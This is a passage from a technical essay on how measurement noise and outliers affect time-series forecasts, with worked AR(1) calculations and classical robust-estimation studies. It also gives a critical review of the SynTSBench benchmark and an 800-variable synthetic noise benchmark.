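Dividing one equation by the other gives $\theta^2 + 3.3\,\theta + 1 = 0$. The solution between −1 and 1 is $\theta = -0.338$, so $\sigma_u^2 = 0.8/0.338 = 2.37$. The noisy series is an ARMA(1,1) process, with one autoregressive and one moving-average term. Granger and Morris showed in 1976 that an autoregressive process of order $p$ plus white noise is an ARMA($p$, $p$) process, and this series is the simplest case. *Estimation in autoregressive model with measurement error* (2011) derives the order-one case for any coefficient between −1 and 1.

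The variance of $u_t$, 2.37, is the mean squared error of the optimal one-step forecast against the observed values. The noise in the next reading accounts for 1 of this, so the error against the clean signal is 1.37. The best estimate of the current $x_t$ from all the noisy values so far has an error variance of 0.578, which gives the same result, 0.64 × 0.578 + 1 = 1.37. *Sensitivity Analysis of Error-Contaminated Time Series Data under Autoregressive Models* (2020) splits the error similarly, into the part from future innovations and the part from not knowing the last value exactly.

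| One-step forecast | MSE against the clean signal | MSE against observed values |
|---|---|---|
| Always the mean, 0 | 2.78 | 3.78 |
| True coefficient: 0.8 × last noisy value | 1.64 | 2.64 |
| Fitted AR(1): 0.59 × last noisy value | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Fitted AR(2) | 1.38 | 2.38 |
| Optimal (ARMA) | 1.37 | 2.37 |

The biased coefficient of 0.59 gives better forecasts than the true one because a noisy reading should get less weight than a clean one. The bias matters to someone who wants to know how persistent the process is, as psychologists do, but much less to someone who only wants to predict the next value. Adding a second lag removes almost all of the remaining gap. A neural network that beats an AR(1) baseline on noisy autoregressive data may therefore have learned only to use that second lag, and its expected error cannot fall below 2.37 either.

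Measured against the observed series, the errors of the AR(1) forecast and the optimal forecast differ by 0.10, or 4%. This difference exceeds two standard errors only after about 385 one-step forecasts. When errors are measured against the clean signal, about 225 forecasts are enough.

A forecaster can also recover the noise and innovation variances from the fitted ARMA model. The noise variance is $-\theta\sigma_u^2/\phi$ = 0.338 × 2.37/0.8 = 1, and the innovation variance is 2.64 − 1.64 × 1 = 1. This works only if θ lies between −φ and 0, so an ARMA(1,1) model with coefficients 0.8 and +0.3 cannot be an AR(1) process plus noise. A forecaster can instead fit the autoregressive coefficient and the two variances directly. *Estimation of Models of Autoregressive Signal Plus White Noise* (Pagano, 1974) proposed an efficient method for this. In the simulations by Schuurman and colleagues, direct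 fitting recovered the parameters better overall than working back from the ARMA model. Direct fitting breaks down as φ approaches zero, because innovations that do not carry forward cannot be distinguished from measurement noise.

### Outliers in the fitting window

Now take away the noise and plant ten additive outliers of size 10, with random signs, in 400 values, which is the rate in the 2020 recipe. Reisen and Fajardo (2011), in *Robust estimation in time series with long and short memory properties*, show that outliers of this kind add their frequency times their squared size to the variance and leave all the other autocovariances unchanged. Here that is 0.025 × 100 = 2.5, and the estimated coefficient becomes

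$$\frac{2.22}{2.78 + 2.5} = 0.42$$

Individual series will vary around this figure by roughly 0.05. If the last observation before the forecast is clean, the expected squared error is 1 + (0.80 − 0.42)² × 2.78 = 1.40, or 40% above the optimum. The prediction interval is affected more. The innovation variance in the fitted model is 5.28 × (1 − 0.42²) = 4.34, so its 95% interval is ±4.1 instead of the correct ±2.0.

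These outliers have the same effect on a linear model as Gaussian noise of variance 2.5, because the autocovariances are identical. If outliers keep arriving at the same rate, the best linear forecast has a clean-signal error of 1.63 and the AR(1) forecast 1.84. But outliers of size 10 are easy to recognise in a series whose standard deviation is 1.67. A forecaster who spots each one and uses the value before it instead has an error of 1.64 when the last value is an outlier, which happens 2.5% of the time, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.02. Gaussian noise of the same variance allows no such improvement. Reporting only the total variance of the disturbances in a test hides this difference.

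The bias also depends on how the outliers are arranged. If all ten are positive and adjacent, they raise the covariance between neighbouring values almost as much as the variance, and the coefficient rises slightly, to about 0.85. A level shift of 10 halfway through the history has the same effect on a larger scale, adding about 25 to both the variance and the covariance. The coefficient becomes 27.2/27.8 = 0.98, close to the value of 1 for a random walk, and the fitted mean lies halfway between the two levels. This hardly matters one step ahead, where the expected squared error is about 1.10, but twelve steps ahead the expected squared error is about 5.3, against 2.8 for the optimal forecast.

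### An event at the forecast origin

Suppose next that the history is clean, the model has the right coefficient, and the last observation is 10 higher than it would otherwise have been. The AR(1) forecast rises by 0.8 × 10 = 8 at step 1 and by $0.8^{12}$ × 10 = 0.7 at step 12. How much it should rise depends on whether the jump is an outlier or a level shift.

| Event of size 10 at the origin | Right change to the forecast, step 1 | Step 12 | Error the AR(1) forecast makes, step 1 | Step 12 |
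|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Innovational outlier | 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 10 | 10 | 2 | 9.3 |

These errors add to the ordinary forecast error caused by the series' own random shocks. With both included, the expected squared error for the additive outlier is 65 at step 1 and 3.2 at step 12. For the level shift, it is 5 at step 1 and 89.5 at step 12. A tester who scores only step 1 will therefore conclude that additive outliers are the more serious problem, while one who scores only step 12 will conclude that level shifts are.

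The last observation alone is not enough to tell which event has occurred, so a forecaster can only weigh the possibilities. If the event is a level shift with probability $q$ and an additive outlier otherwise, changing the forecast by $10q$ at every horizon minimises the expected squared error. The AR(1) forecast moves by 8 at step 1, which would be right for $q = 0.8$, and by 0.7 at step 12, which would be right for $q = 0.07$. No single value of $q$ justifies both changes. The AR(1) forecast is consistent only if every surprise is an innovation, as the model assumes.

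Later observations help the forecast recover from some events more than others. The next table shows how much each event adds to the correct model's one-step errors as new data arrive.

| Event | When it occurs | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 10 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovational outlier | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change (decay 0.7) | 10 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.49 |
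| Level shift | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary one-step errors have a standard deviation of 1, so one further observation is enough to identify the additive outlier. The level shift takes longer, but four further errors averaging 2, with a standard error of 0.5, are fairly conclusive. The temporary change and the innovational outlier remain nearly indistinguishable however many observations follow, because all the later differences between them total only 1.4 standard deviations. Moving the event one step back from the forecast origin therefore changes the test a great deal.

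### Why position decides what a test measures

An outlier in the fitting window distorts the coefficients, and one at the forecast origin distorts the forecast directly. The two effects interact. The table gives the expected squared error one step ahead.

| | Last value clean | Last value carries an outlier of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 0.80, from a clean fitting window | 1.0 | 65 |
| Coefficient 0.42, from a window with ten outliers | 1.4 | 19 |

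The model with the distorted coefficient forecasts far better after an outlier because it gives the last value less weight. A tester who trains on clean data and then plants an outlier at the forecast origin therefore gets a much worse result than one who also contaminates the training data. The two results measure different effects, and neither alone measures the robustness of an AR(1) model. Averaging over random outlier positions mixes them in proportions that depend on the length of the series.

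No model could have forecast an outlier in the scored window, so the error it adds doesn't reflect the model's quality. Suppose a test scores twelve steps from one origin. The optimal forecast has an average squared error of 2.37 over those steps (the same as in the noise example, by coincidence), and always forecasting the mean gives 2.78, which is 17% worse. One outlier of 10 among the twelve scored values adds 100/12 = 8.3 to both, raising them to 10.7 and 11.1 and shrinking the gap to 4%. Scoring against the clean signal avoids this.

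With a rolling origin, the same outlier adds 100 to the squared error when it is the value to be forecast, and 64 at the next step, when it is the last observation. Only the 64 depends on the model. If the test also refits the model at every origin, the outlier soon enters the fitting window too. To separate these effects, a tester has to fix the outlier's position relative to the origin and score against the clean signal.

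### The classical studies

Forecasters worked out most of these effects before 1995. *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models* (Ledolter, 1989) derives how much one overlooked additive outlier increases the mean squared forecast error at any horizon. The increase comes from the outlier carrying over into the forecast and from bias in the estimated coefficients. In the special cases Ledolter examined, the increase was rather small unless the outlier fell close to the forecast origin. Prediction intervals were quite sensitive to the outlier wherever it fell, because it inflates the estimated innovation variance.

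A single outlier of 10 in 100 values adds 1 to the variance, just as the noise did, so the coefficient again falls to 0.59. If the last value is clean, the squared error of the forecast rises by only 12%, but the interval becomes 57% wider. In an AR(1) model, the carry-over disappears as soon as one normal value follows the outlier. In models with a moving-average term, it fades more slowly. In the ARMA model for the noisy series, an outlier of 10 moves the next forecast by 4.6 if it is at the forecast origin, by 1.6 if it is one step earlier and by 0.5 if it is two steps earlier.

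Ledolter's reassuring result covers only additive outliers. Trivez (1995), in *Level shifts, temporary changes and forecasting*, found that leaving level shifts and temporary changes untreated makes point forecasts considerably less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends on the ARIMA model and on how far the shift or change is from the forecast origin.

Chen and Liu's *Joint Estimation*, the source of the four outlier types, gives a procedure for correcting this. It fits an ARIMA model, tests every time point for each type of outlier, removes the most significant one and tests again until none exceeds a threshold. It then refits the model and repeats the search. Next it estimates all the outlier effects together, drops those that are no longer significant, re-estimates the coefficients and searches once more using these cleaner values. To test the procedure, Chen and Liu simulated 500 series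 of 100 values for each case. The table gives average estimates for an AR(1) process with a true coefficient of 0.6 and one event at position 40, five innovation standard deviations in size, using a threshold of 3.

| Event | No correction | After the procedure | Type and position known in advance | Runs with type and position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 0.489 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 99% |
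| Innovational outlier | 0.569 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 97% |
| Temporary change | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.570 | 98% |
| Level shift | 0.895 | 0.692 | 0.567 | 89% |

Even with perfect knowledge, the estimates fall a little short of 0.6, as they usually do in short series. As in the worked example, the additive outlier pulls the coefficient down and the level shift pushes it up. The procedure removes almost all of the error from the outlier but only about 60% of the error from the level shift. Smaller events are harder to identify, and at three standard deviations the procedure correctly identified 64% of additive outliers and 22% of level shifts. Lowering the threshold to 2.25 raised the share of additive outliers identified to 89%, but also wrongly flagged about four good values per series.

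Chen and Liu also report that pairs of additive outliers harmed the estimates more near the beginning or end of a series than in the middle. I would not rely on this for the AR(1) series. Two neighbouring outliers of sizes 4 and 3 barely change a coefficient of 0.6 if they have the same sign, giving (0.94 + 0.12)/(1.56 + 0.25) ≈ 0.58, but lower it to about 0.45 if the signs are opposite. The average estimates were 0.56 for pairs in the middle and 0.42 and 0.44 for pairs near the ends, so a difference in sign fits these averages better than a difference in position.

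The study evaluated coefficients and detection rates, with the correct model given in advance, but not forecasts. A companion paper, *Forecasting time series with outliers* (Chen and Liu, 1993), covers forecasts when outliers occur at or near the origin, including the effect of mistaking one type for another. It recommends estimating the model with the joint procedure first, then searching again near the origin with a lower threshold. The AR(1) series supports this advice. If a surprise of size $s$ at the origin is an additive outlier, keeping it adds $0.64s^2$ to the squared error, and if it is a genuine innovation, deleting it adds the same amount. Since the two mistakes add the same error, a threshold set high to avoid false alarms across a hundred time points is too strict for a decision about one.

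### Estimation that limits the damage

Detection can fail when there are many outliers, because together they inflate the spread used to test each one. Statisticians call this masking. Muler, Peña and Yohai (2009), in *Robust estimation for ARMA models*, simulated 500 series of 200 values from an AR(1) process with a coefficient of 0.5 and put an additive outlier at every tenth value. The table gives the typical error of the estimated coefficient, calculated by taking the square root of the mean squared errors they report.

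| Method | No outliers | Outliers of size 4 | Outliers of size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Chen–Liu procedure, stricter threshold (about 3.5) | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Chen–Liu procedure, threshold 3 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Muler and colleagues' robust estimate | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The maximum-likelihood figures follow from the earlier formula with a small change. Outliers of size 6 at every tenth point, all of the same sign, add 3.24 to the variance of 1.33 and reduce the covariance of 0.67 by 0.36. The estimate is therefore about 0.07, which is 0.43 too low. An outlier of 6 is then only about 2.5 residual standard deviations above the mean, so a threshold of 3 misses many of the outliers.

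The robust estimate avoids the search. In an AR(1) model an outlier spoils two residuals, its own and the next one (the 10 and the −8 in the earlier table). Muler and colleagues protect the second by cutting back any implausibly large residual before it enters the next prediction. They then fit the coefficients with a loss function that stops growing for large residuals, so a few very large ones have little influence. Because this could distort the fit to clean data, the method also fits an ordinary ARMA model and keeps whichever of the two fits better. On series without outliers, the estimate had 80% to 86% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood. It did worse with outliers of size 4 than with outliers of size 6, since moderate outliers are harder to tell from ordinary variation. A test that adds only very large outliers will therefore overstate how well a robust method handles moderate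 ones.

Reisen and Fajardo review another approach, which replaces the ordinary autocovariance. The covariance of two variables depends on how much more their sum varies than their difference. This approach measures both spreads with a statistic based on the smaller distances between pairs of values, which a few extreme values hardly affect. One sufficiently large outlier can ruin the ordinary autocovariance, but this version tolerates contamination of up to 25% of the series.

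Outliers distort estimates more in short, strongly cyclical series than in the AR(1) example. *Bounded Influence Propagation τ-Estimation* (2016), which extends the method of Muler and colleagues, simulates an AR(4) process with only 75 values. The true size of the first coefficient is 2.76. Maximum likelihood estimates averaged 2.73 without outliers, 2.22 with a single additive outlier and 0.53 with a patch of them. Adding a three-sigma rule for outliers lowered the average to 2.51 on the clean series and 2.03 with the single outlier, further from the true value in both cases.

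Cleaning real series has mixed results too. For a 1988 Census Bureau report, *Outliers in Time Series*, researchers fitted ARIMA models to 60 monthly series and found additive outliers in 44 of them. Adjusting the outliers raised the average error one to three months ahead in 13 of those series and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other 31. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Marczak and Proietti, who found that prompt detection of level shifts near the end of a series can improve forecasts.

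During the pandemic, forecasters faced the problem at the origin with real data. In *Getting Back on Track*, Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2024) forecast Norwegian household consumption with a model that links it to income and wealth. Consumption fell by almost 20% in the first half of 2020. They compared the results of treating the nine quarters from early 2020 to early 2022 as additive outliers, innovational outliers or ordinary data. The additive treatment gave the best forecasts for the period after the pandemic, especially when one normal quarter had followed the extreme ones. Their simulations gave the same ranking.

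In the worked series, an additive correction replaces the extreme value with the model's prediction, so the outlier of 10 no longer affects the forecast. An innovational correction keeps the shock from affecting the coefficients but leaves the extreme value as the starting point, so the next forecast is still off by 8. The additive correction was right for Norway because consumption quickly returned to near its old path. That knowledge came from outside the series, from the end of the lockdowns. If the same correction is applied to a level shift of 10 at the forecast origin, the forecast misses by 10 at every step. Without the correction, it would miss by 2 at step 1 and by 9.3 at step 12.

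## SynTSBench and a multivariate noise benchmark: raising noise and outliers step by step

The effects in the last section could be worked out by hand because an AR(1) model has a formula for its best forecast. A neural network has no such formula, so a tester has to raise the noise or the number of outliers in steps and record the error each time. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for fifteen models in *SynTSBench*, and Janßen and colleagues did it for four.

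### Clean signals with a known optimum

Tan and colleagues begin with signals that are fixed functions of time, so a forecaster who knew the function would make no error. The noise tests use five of these signals: a straight line, an S-shaped logistic curve, one sine wave, a sum of two sine waves and a sum of five. Each series has 5,000 values, with the first 70% used for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. The models always read 96 values and forecast up to 192 steps ahead on clean trends and waves, and 96 steps ahead in the tests with noise and outliers.

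The benchmark adds Gaussian measurement noise at 30, 20, 10, 0 and −10 decibels. At −10 decibels the noise has ten times the variance of the signal. The table gives the mean squared error of six models, measured against both the observed values and the clean signal. TimesNet is a convolutional network, PaiFilter filters frequencies, and DLinear is a linear model. PatchTST and Autoformer are transformers, which weigh past values with an attention mechanism. N-HiTS is a stack of plain feed-forward layers that forecasts at several time scales.

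| Model | No noise | 10 dB, observed | 10 dB, clean signal | −10 dB, observed | −10 dB, clean signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 0.00004 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 1.033 | 0.025 |
| PaiFilter | 0.000002 | 0.131 | 0.004 | 1.038 | 0.030 |
| DLinear | 0.0008 | 0.139 | 0.012 | 1.063 | 0.054 |
| PatchTST | 0.005 | 0.139 | 0.013 | 1.086 | 0.082 |
| Autoformer | 0.185 | 0.340 | 0.215 | 1.070 | 0.065 |
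| N-HiTS | 0.00004 | 0.354 | 0.197 | 2.199 | 1.222 |
| Optimum | 0 | 0.127 | 0 | 1.0045 | 0 |

At −10 decibels, fourteen of the fifteen models have observed errors between 1.03 and 1.09. Their clean-signal errors run from 0.025 to 0.082.

### Why the observed error flattens out

For TimesNet at −10 decibels, the clean-signal error of 0.025 plus the noise variance of about 1.005 gives 1.030, close to the observed error of 1.033. Tan and colleagues compute these errors on normalised data with a variance of about 1. In a sine wave with this much noise, the wave supplies 1/11 of the variance, or 0.09, and the noise supplies 0.91. A perfect forecast therefore scores 0.91 against the observed values, and a forecast that is always the mean scores 1.00. Every useful model has to fit into that narrow gap. (The reported optimum of 1.0045 is higher, probably because of the trend signals and the particular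 noise drawn.)

For twelve of the fifteen models, the observed errors at −10 decibels give almost the same order as the clean-signal errors, because all twelve face the same noise and it cancels when one model is compared with another. The relative differences between models are much smaller, though. PatchTST's clean-signal error is 3.2 times that of TimesNet, but its observed error is only 5% higher. Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the observed error can't distinguish the models at this noise level is therefore slightly too strong.

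Comparisons between models are unreliable when the models are scored on different test sets. The variance of 1,000 noise values differs from draw to draw by about 4.5%, nearly as much as the gap between TimesNet and PatchTST. The benchmark seems to have a similar problem. At 10 decibels, subtracting the clean-signal error from the observed error leaves between 0.123 and 0.127 for twelve models but about 0.157 for the other three (CATS, N-BEATS and N-HiTS), so the test data for those three must have had more noise or a different scale. As a result, CATS, a transformer, has a lower clean-signal error than DLinear (0.0075 against 0.0118) but a higher observed error (0.165 against 0.139).

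### Reading the clean-signal error

No model that reads only 96 noisy values could reach the clean-signal error of zero that the table lists as optimal. Even a model that had learned the exact shape of a sine wave would have to estimate the wave's position in its cycle from those values. The resulting error is about the noise variance divided by 96, or 0.01 at −10 decibels, so TimesNet's 0.025 is much closer to the best possible result than a comparison with zero suggests.

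N-HiTS is among the more accurate models without noise, but it seems to carry the noise in its input straight into the forecast. At −10 decibels, its error against the clean signal is 1.22. A forecast that repeated the noisy value from one cycle earlier would have an error equal to the noise variance, about 1.0.

Clean-signal errors at different noise levels can't be compared directly, because normalisation shrinks the signal when noise is added. At −10 decibels, the normalised signal has only one eleventh of the variance it has without noise. Autoformer's error falls from 0.185 without noise to 0.065 at −10 decibels, but multiplying the second figure by 11 gives an error of about 0.7 of the signal's variance, so Autoformer has lost most of the signal.

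Tan and colleagues also report that transformers lose the most accuracy as noise increases. Another possible reason for the loss is width, the length of a network's internal vector, which is fixed for each model. The three models with a width of 16 (TimesNet, TimeMixer and TimeKAN) have clean-signal errors of 0.025 to 0.031 at −10 decibels. Five models with a width of 512 have errors of 0.043 to 0.082, and two of those, TSMixer and SegRNN, are not transformers. A wide network can easily memorise noise in a training set of 3,500 values. TexFilter, a sister model of PaiFilter, is an exception, with a width of 512 and an error of 0.032. Running PatchTST at a width of 16 would help show whether its architecture is to blame.

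The other noise distributions hardly changed the ranking. PaiFilter was best or joint best in four of the six cases and within 0.0003 of the best in the other two. Tan and colleagues credit it with superior robustness to extreme outliers because of its results with heavy-tailed noise, but the margins are tiny. With Lévy noise at the heavier-tailed setting (α = 1.2), PaiFilter, TimeKAN, TimeMixer and TimesNet all have an error of 0.0099. Lévy noise with α below 2 has infinite theoretical variance, so the signal-to-noise ratio depends on a few extreme values in the sample. After normalisation, those values make the rest of the series small, which makes the errors small too.

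### Outliers that only the training data contain

For the outlier tests, Tan and colleagues start from series with 20 decibels of noise and put additive outliers at random positions in 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the values. Other series get one, three or five pulses, each disturbing a run of neighbouring values. Two more groups have level shifts and changes of trend. All of these outliers fall in the first 80% of the series, so none lies in the scored window. This avoids the problem described in the last section, where one outlier among the scored values hides the differences between models.

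It also means the test inputs are almost always clean. With 96 input values and 1,000 test values, only about the first tenth of the test forecasts could start from data that include an outlier. The test therefore measures how well a model learns from contaminated data. SynTSBench almost never has an outlier at the forecast origin, where outliers did far more damage to the one-step AR(1) forecast in the last section.

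| Model | No outliers | 1% outliers | 10% outliers | 3 pulses | Larger level shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| TimeKAN | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| TimesNet | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| SegRNN | 0.086 | 0.084 | 0.067 | 0.108 | 0.089 |
| TSMixer | 0.028 | 0.066 | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.048 |
| N-HiTS | 0.041 | 0.217 | 0.416 | 42.4 | 0.023 |

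Tan and colleagues summarise the outlier and pulse results by relative degradation, which is the increase in error divided by the error without outliers. By this measure, error barely changes for N-BEATS and TimeKAN, rises by 5% for TimeMixer, and rises by 342% for TSMixer. The table of average errors gives a larger rise for TSMixer, about 446% over the seven outlier and pulse cases, perhaps because the 342% figure averages the ratios for individual series.

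Dividing by a model's own starting error favors models that were already inaccurate. SegRNN's average error over the same seven cases is only 3.5% above its starting error, so it looks almost as robust as TimeMixer, but its starting error is four times TimeMixer's. The distortion would be far worse on noise-free data, where the models' errors span five orders of magnitude. Adding noise at 30 decibels multiplies PaiFilter's clean-signal error by about 40 and lowers Autoformer's, yet Autoformer's error is still more than a thousand times PaiFilter's.

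The 20 decibels of background noise limits the distortion but makes real damage hard to see. In the noise tests at that level, PaiFilter has an observed error of 0.0142, of which only 0.0007 is clean-signal error. If outliers in the training data doubled the clean-signal error, the observed error would rise by only 5%, so a model whose observed error "barely changes" may have become twice as bad at finding the signal.

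With five pulses, eight of the fifteen models have lower errors than with none, and TimeKAN's error drops by a third. The most likely reason is again normalisation, since the scores are divided by the variance of the training data, which outliers raise. If the variance rises by 20%, every error falls by 17% even if the forecasts stay the same. As with MASE, scoring all versions of a series in the units of the clean one would have prevented this. Measuring error against the clean signal would also have removed the background noise from the scores.

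TSMixer's error at 10% outliers is seven times its error without them, which is too large a difference for any of these objections to explain away. But the error does not rise smoothly. It is 0.134 at 0.5% outliers and 0.066 at 1%. N-HiTS is even more erratic, with errors of 0.037, 42.4 and 3.9 for one, three and five pulses. Tan and colleagues give no error bars because, they say, the patterns are deterministic. But the noise, the positions of the outliers and the starting weights of the networks are all random, and a few repeated runs would have shown how much of this variation is due to chance.

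Level shifts did little harm to most models. By test time, the series has usually been at its new level for more than 96 steps, so the input window contains only values from after the shift. Most of the networks also subtract the mean of each input window before forecasting and add it back afterwards, which makes the level irrelevant. Tan and colleagues name SegRNN, DLinear and TSMixer as the three models without this normalisation. The larger shift raised TSMixer's error by 75% and DLinear's by 20%.

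A separate experiment shows a drawback of that protection. A 96-step window of a triangle wave with a period of 400 steps often contains only a straight line, so a model needs the line's level to predict when it will turn. TSMixer forecast the turning point correctly, while most of the normalised models continued the line or forecast the turn in the wrong place. When Tan and colleagues removed normalisation from iTransformer, a transformer that applies attention across variables, its forecasts improved greatly. Subtracting the mean can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the level of a series carries information, and a test with level shifts alone would always favour it.

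### ARMA processes and a network that loses to a constant

All the signals so far are fixed functions with added measurement noise. SynTSBench also includes processes driven by random shocks (innovations). For these, Tan and colleagues forecast ten steps ahead and compare the networks with classical methods. One ARMA process depends on a value 50 steps back. The table gives mean squared errors in the original units.

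| Process | Fitted ARIMA | Best network | Always the mean | Naive | N-HiTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1) | 6.09 | 6.47 (DLinear) | 8.71 | 9.24 | 9.96 |
| ARMA(2,2) | 4.20 | 4.46 (TimeKAN) | 4.80 | 7.96 | 6.56 |
| ARMA with lag 50 | 1.01 | 1.04 (DLinear) | 1.98 | 3.94 | 1.89 |
| Random walk | – | 5.51 (SegRNN) | – | 5.38 | 21.8 |
| White noise | – | 0.988 (TSMixer) | 0.986 | – | 1.69 |

The fitted ARIMA model leads on all three ARMA processes. Tan and colleagues call this a slight edge, and the best network is only about 6% behind on the first two. But on ARMA(2,2), the error of a constant forecast is just 14% above that of ARIMA, which leaves little room for improvement, and TimeKAN achieves 57% of that possible gain. Six of the fifteen networks do worse than the constant, including TimesNet, the best model under heavy noise. Recovering a fixed wave from noise evidently requires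 something different from forecasting a process in which past shocks affect later values.

The comparison somewhat favours ARIMA, because ARIMA comes from the family that generated the data and can use the entire history before each forecast, while the networks take 96 values as input. For processes with a short memory, the extra history should make little difference to the forecasts, though it does help estimate the coefficients.

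The random walk's reported error can be checked against its expected value. If the innovations have a variance of 1, the naive forecast has an expected squared error of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second and so on, which averages 5.5 over ten steps, close to the reported 5.38. TSMixer's error is 84.5, almost 16 times the naive forecast's. A random walk can reach levels in the test period that never occurred in training, and TSMixer has no normalisation to bring them back into range.

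The best possible forecast for white noise is a constant, which has an error of about 1. N-HiTS has an error of 1.69, which means that its forecasts have a variance of about 0.7 when they should not vary at all. The configuration may be more responsible for this than the design. The settings allow 1,500 training steps for three blocks, each with two layers of 512 units, or roughly a million weights for 3,500 training values. A run that stopped at the best validation error should have ended near 1. N-BEATS, an earlier design with layers of the same width, scores 1.06. Before blaming the architecture, a tester would want to try N-HiTS with a smaller network and early stopping. The later results on series with breaks need the same caution.

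Tan and colleagues also ran thirteen of the models, all but N-HiTS and TimeLLM, on eight public data sets. The top three models were the same, in the same order, as on a group of simulated series that imitate data such as retail sales and sensor readings, and the two full rankings have a correlation of 0.85. Ranking the models by clean-signal error at −10 decibels gives a correlation of only 0.37 with the public-data ranking. TimesNet drops from first in that noise test to ninth on the public data, and PatchTST rises from last to fifth. Public data sets probably contain far less noise than that, so results at this extreme setting are of little use for predicting how models will perform on them.

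### A benchmark with 800 variables

Janßen and colleagues test fewer models on larger and more complicated data. Each data set has 800 variables and 35,040 time steps, or four years of hourly values. A variable's signal is a weighted sum of components. A trend component has the form $a k^b$ at step $k$, and a seasonal component is a sine wave, a smoothed sawtooth or a smoothed square wave, with random phase and frequency. The generator assigns components one at a time, favouring variables that have received few so far. The noise is also a weighted sum, drawn from five types. In the table, $\varepsilon_k$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

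| Noise type | Value at step $k$ | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| White | $\varepsilon_k$ | Random measurement error |
| Brownian | $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_k$ | Disturbances that accumulate |
| Impulse | A few narrow bumps at random times | Hardware glitches, transmission errors |
| Trend | Trend component × $\varepsilon_k$ | Uncertainty that grows with long-term drift |
| Seasonal | Seasonal component × $\varepsilon_k$ | Larger errors at seasonal peaks |

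The generator scales the signal and the noise to a variance of 1 each and then adds them with the weights

$$w_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\text{SNR}+2r\sqrt{\text{SNR}}}}, \qquad w_{\text{signal}} = \sqrt{\text{SNR}}\; w_{\text{noise}}$$

Here SNR is the ratio of the variances, not a decibel value, and $r$ is the sample correlation between the signal and the noise. The formula keeps the variance of the sum at exactly 1. With a ratio of 1 and no correlation, both weights are 0.71. The tests use ratios of 1000, 100, 10 and 1, plus a version without noise. The noisiest test is therefore at 0 decibels, while SynTSBench goes down to −10.

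The frequencies fall into seven bands, counted in cycles over the whole series. The lowest band runs from 1 to 500 cycles, so one cycle takes at least 70 steps. The highest runs from 16,000 to 16,500, where a cycle takes just over two steps. Each model takes 96 steps as input and forecasts the next 96. The models are S-Mamba (a state-space model, which updates a hidden state at each step), iTransformer, Autoformer and R-Linear, a linear model that handles each variable separately. All four train on noisy data for five epochs, or passes through the training set. Janßen and colleagues score them only against the clean signal and run every setting nine times, combining three data sets with three sets of starting weights.

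Without noise or trend, S-Mamba had the lowest error in the band from 6,000 to 6,500 cycles, at 0.044 on sawtooth waves and 0.08 to 0.09 on sine and square waves. Autoformer also did best on sawtooth waves (0.088, against 0.175 for sine and 0.212 for square waves). R-Linear and iTransformer did best on sine waves, though R-Linear's error there was still 0.313. All the models did badly in the lowest band, where the error was on average 0.575 higher than in the 6,000 band. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to the 96-step window, which is too short to hold a full cycle of a wave with fewer than 365 cycles in the series, so a model may mistake part of the wave for a trend.

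With white noise, errors rose as the signal-to-noise ratio fell, as expected. For S-Mamba on sawtooth waves, the error at a ratio of 1 was 0.597 higher than without noise. For all noise types, most of the improvement came by ratios of 10 to 100. S-Mamba was more sensitive to trend noise and iTransformer to seasonal noise. R-Linear's error was so high from the start that cleaner data hardly lowered it. SegRNN looks robust in SynTSBench for the same reason. Autoformer's results varied widely between runs on sine and square waves.

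### Brownian noise and the clean signal

At a ratio of 1, Brownian noise did the most damage to all four models, partly because of how the forecasts are scored. A random walk scaled to a variance of 1 over 35,040 steps is nearly constant within a 96-step window, where its change has a variance of less than 0.02. The models are trained to forecast noisy values, which include this constant, so a sensible forecast includes it too. Three of the four models also preserve it by subtracting the window's mean and adding it back. But the score compares the forecast with a signal that lacks the constant. At a ratio of 1, the resulting penalty is about 0.5, the variance of the weighted noise.

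Brownian noise would have added very little error to the same forecasts if they had been scored against the observed values. Scoring against the observed values or the clean signal gives the same best forecast for white noise, but not for Brownian noise. Someone who wants to predict the readings of a drifting sensor should score against the observed values, while someone who wants the true temperature should score against the clean signal. In the second case, the models also need clean training targets or some other way to learn that the drift is an error.

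The scale of the target is also uncertain, though this matters less. At a ratio of 1, the signal inside the noisy data has a standard deviation of 0.71, but Janßen and colleagues' printed scoring formula uses the unweighted signal, which has a standard deviation of 1. If their code does the same, a model that recovered the weighted signal perfectly would still have an error of (1 − 0.71)², or about 0.09. If the code uses the weighted signal, a constant forecast would have an error of 0.5, lower than S-Mamba's 0.6 or more.

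Adding a trend to the signal lowered the errors of all four models. Janßen and colleagues suggest that a trend acts as an anchor during training. A simpler explanation is that the total variance is always normalised to 1, so a trend leaves less of it for the waves. A trend that spans four years is also nearly flat over 96 steps, which makes it easy to forecast. If the trend accounts for half the variance and a model forecasts it well, the error from the waves is halved even if the model handles them no better.

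### Where the two benchmarks disagree

The clearest conflict concerns linear models. Tan and colleagues' DLinear has errors below one billionth on a sum of ten sine waves, while R-Linear has an error of 0.313 on noise-free sine waves. Janßen and colleagues put this down to limited expressivity, since a separate linear model for each variable can't capture the relations between 800 of them. But a sine wave needs no help from other variables. Any wave with angular frequency $\omega$ follows the rule

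$$x_t = 2\cos(\omega)\, x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$$

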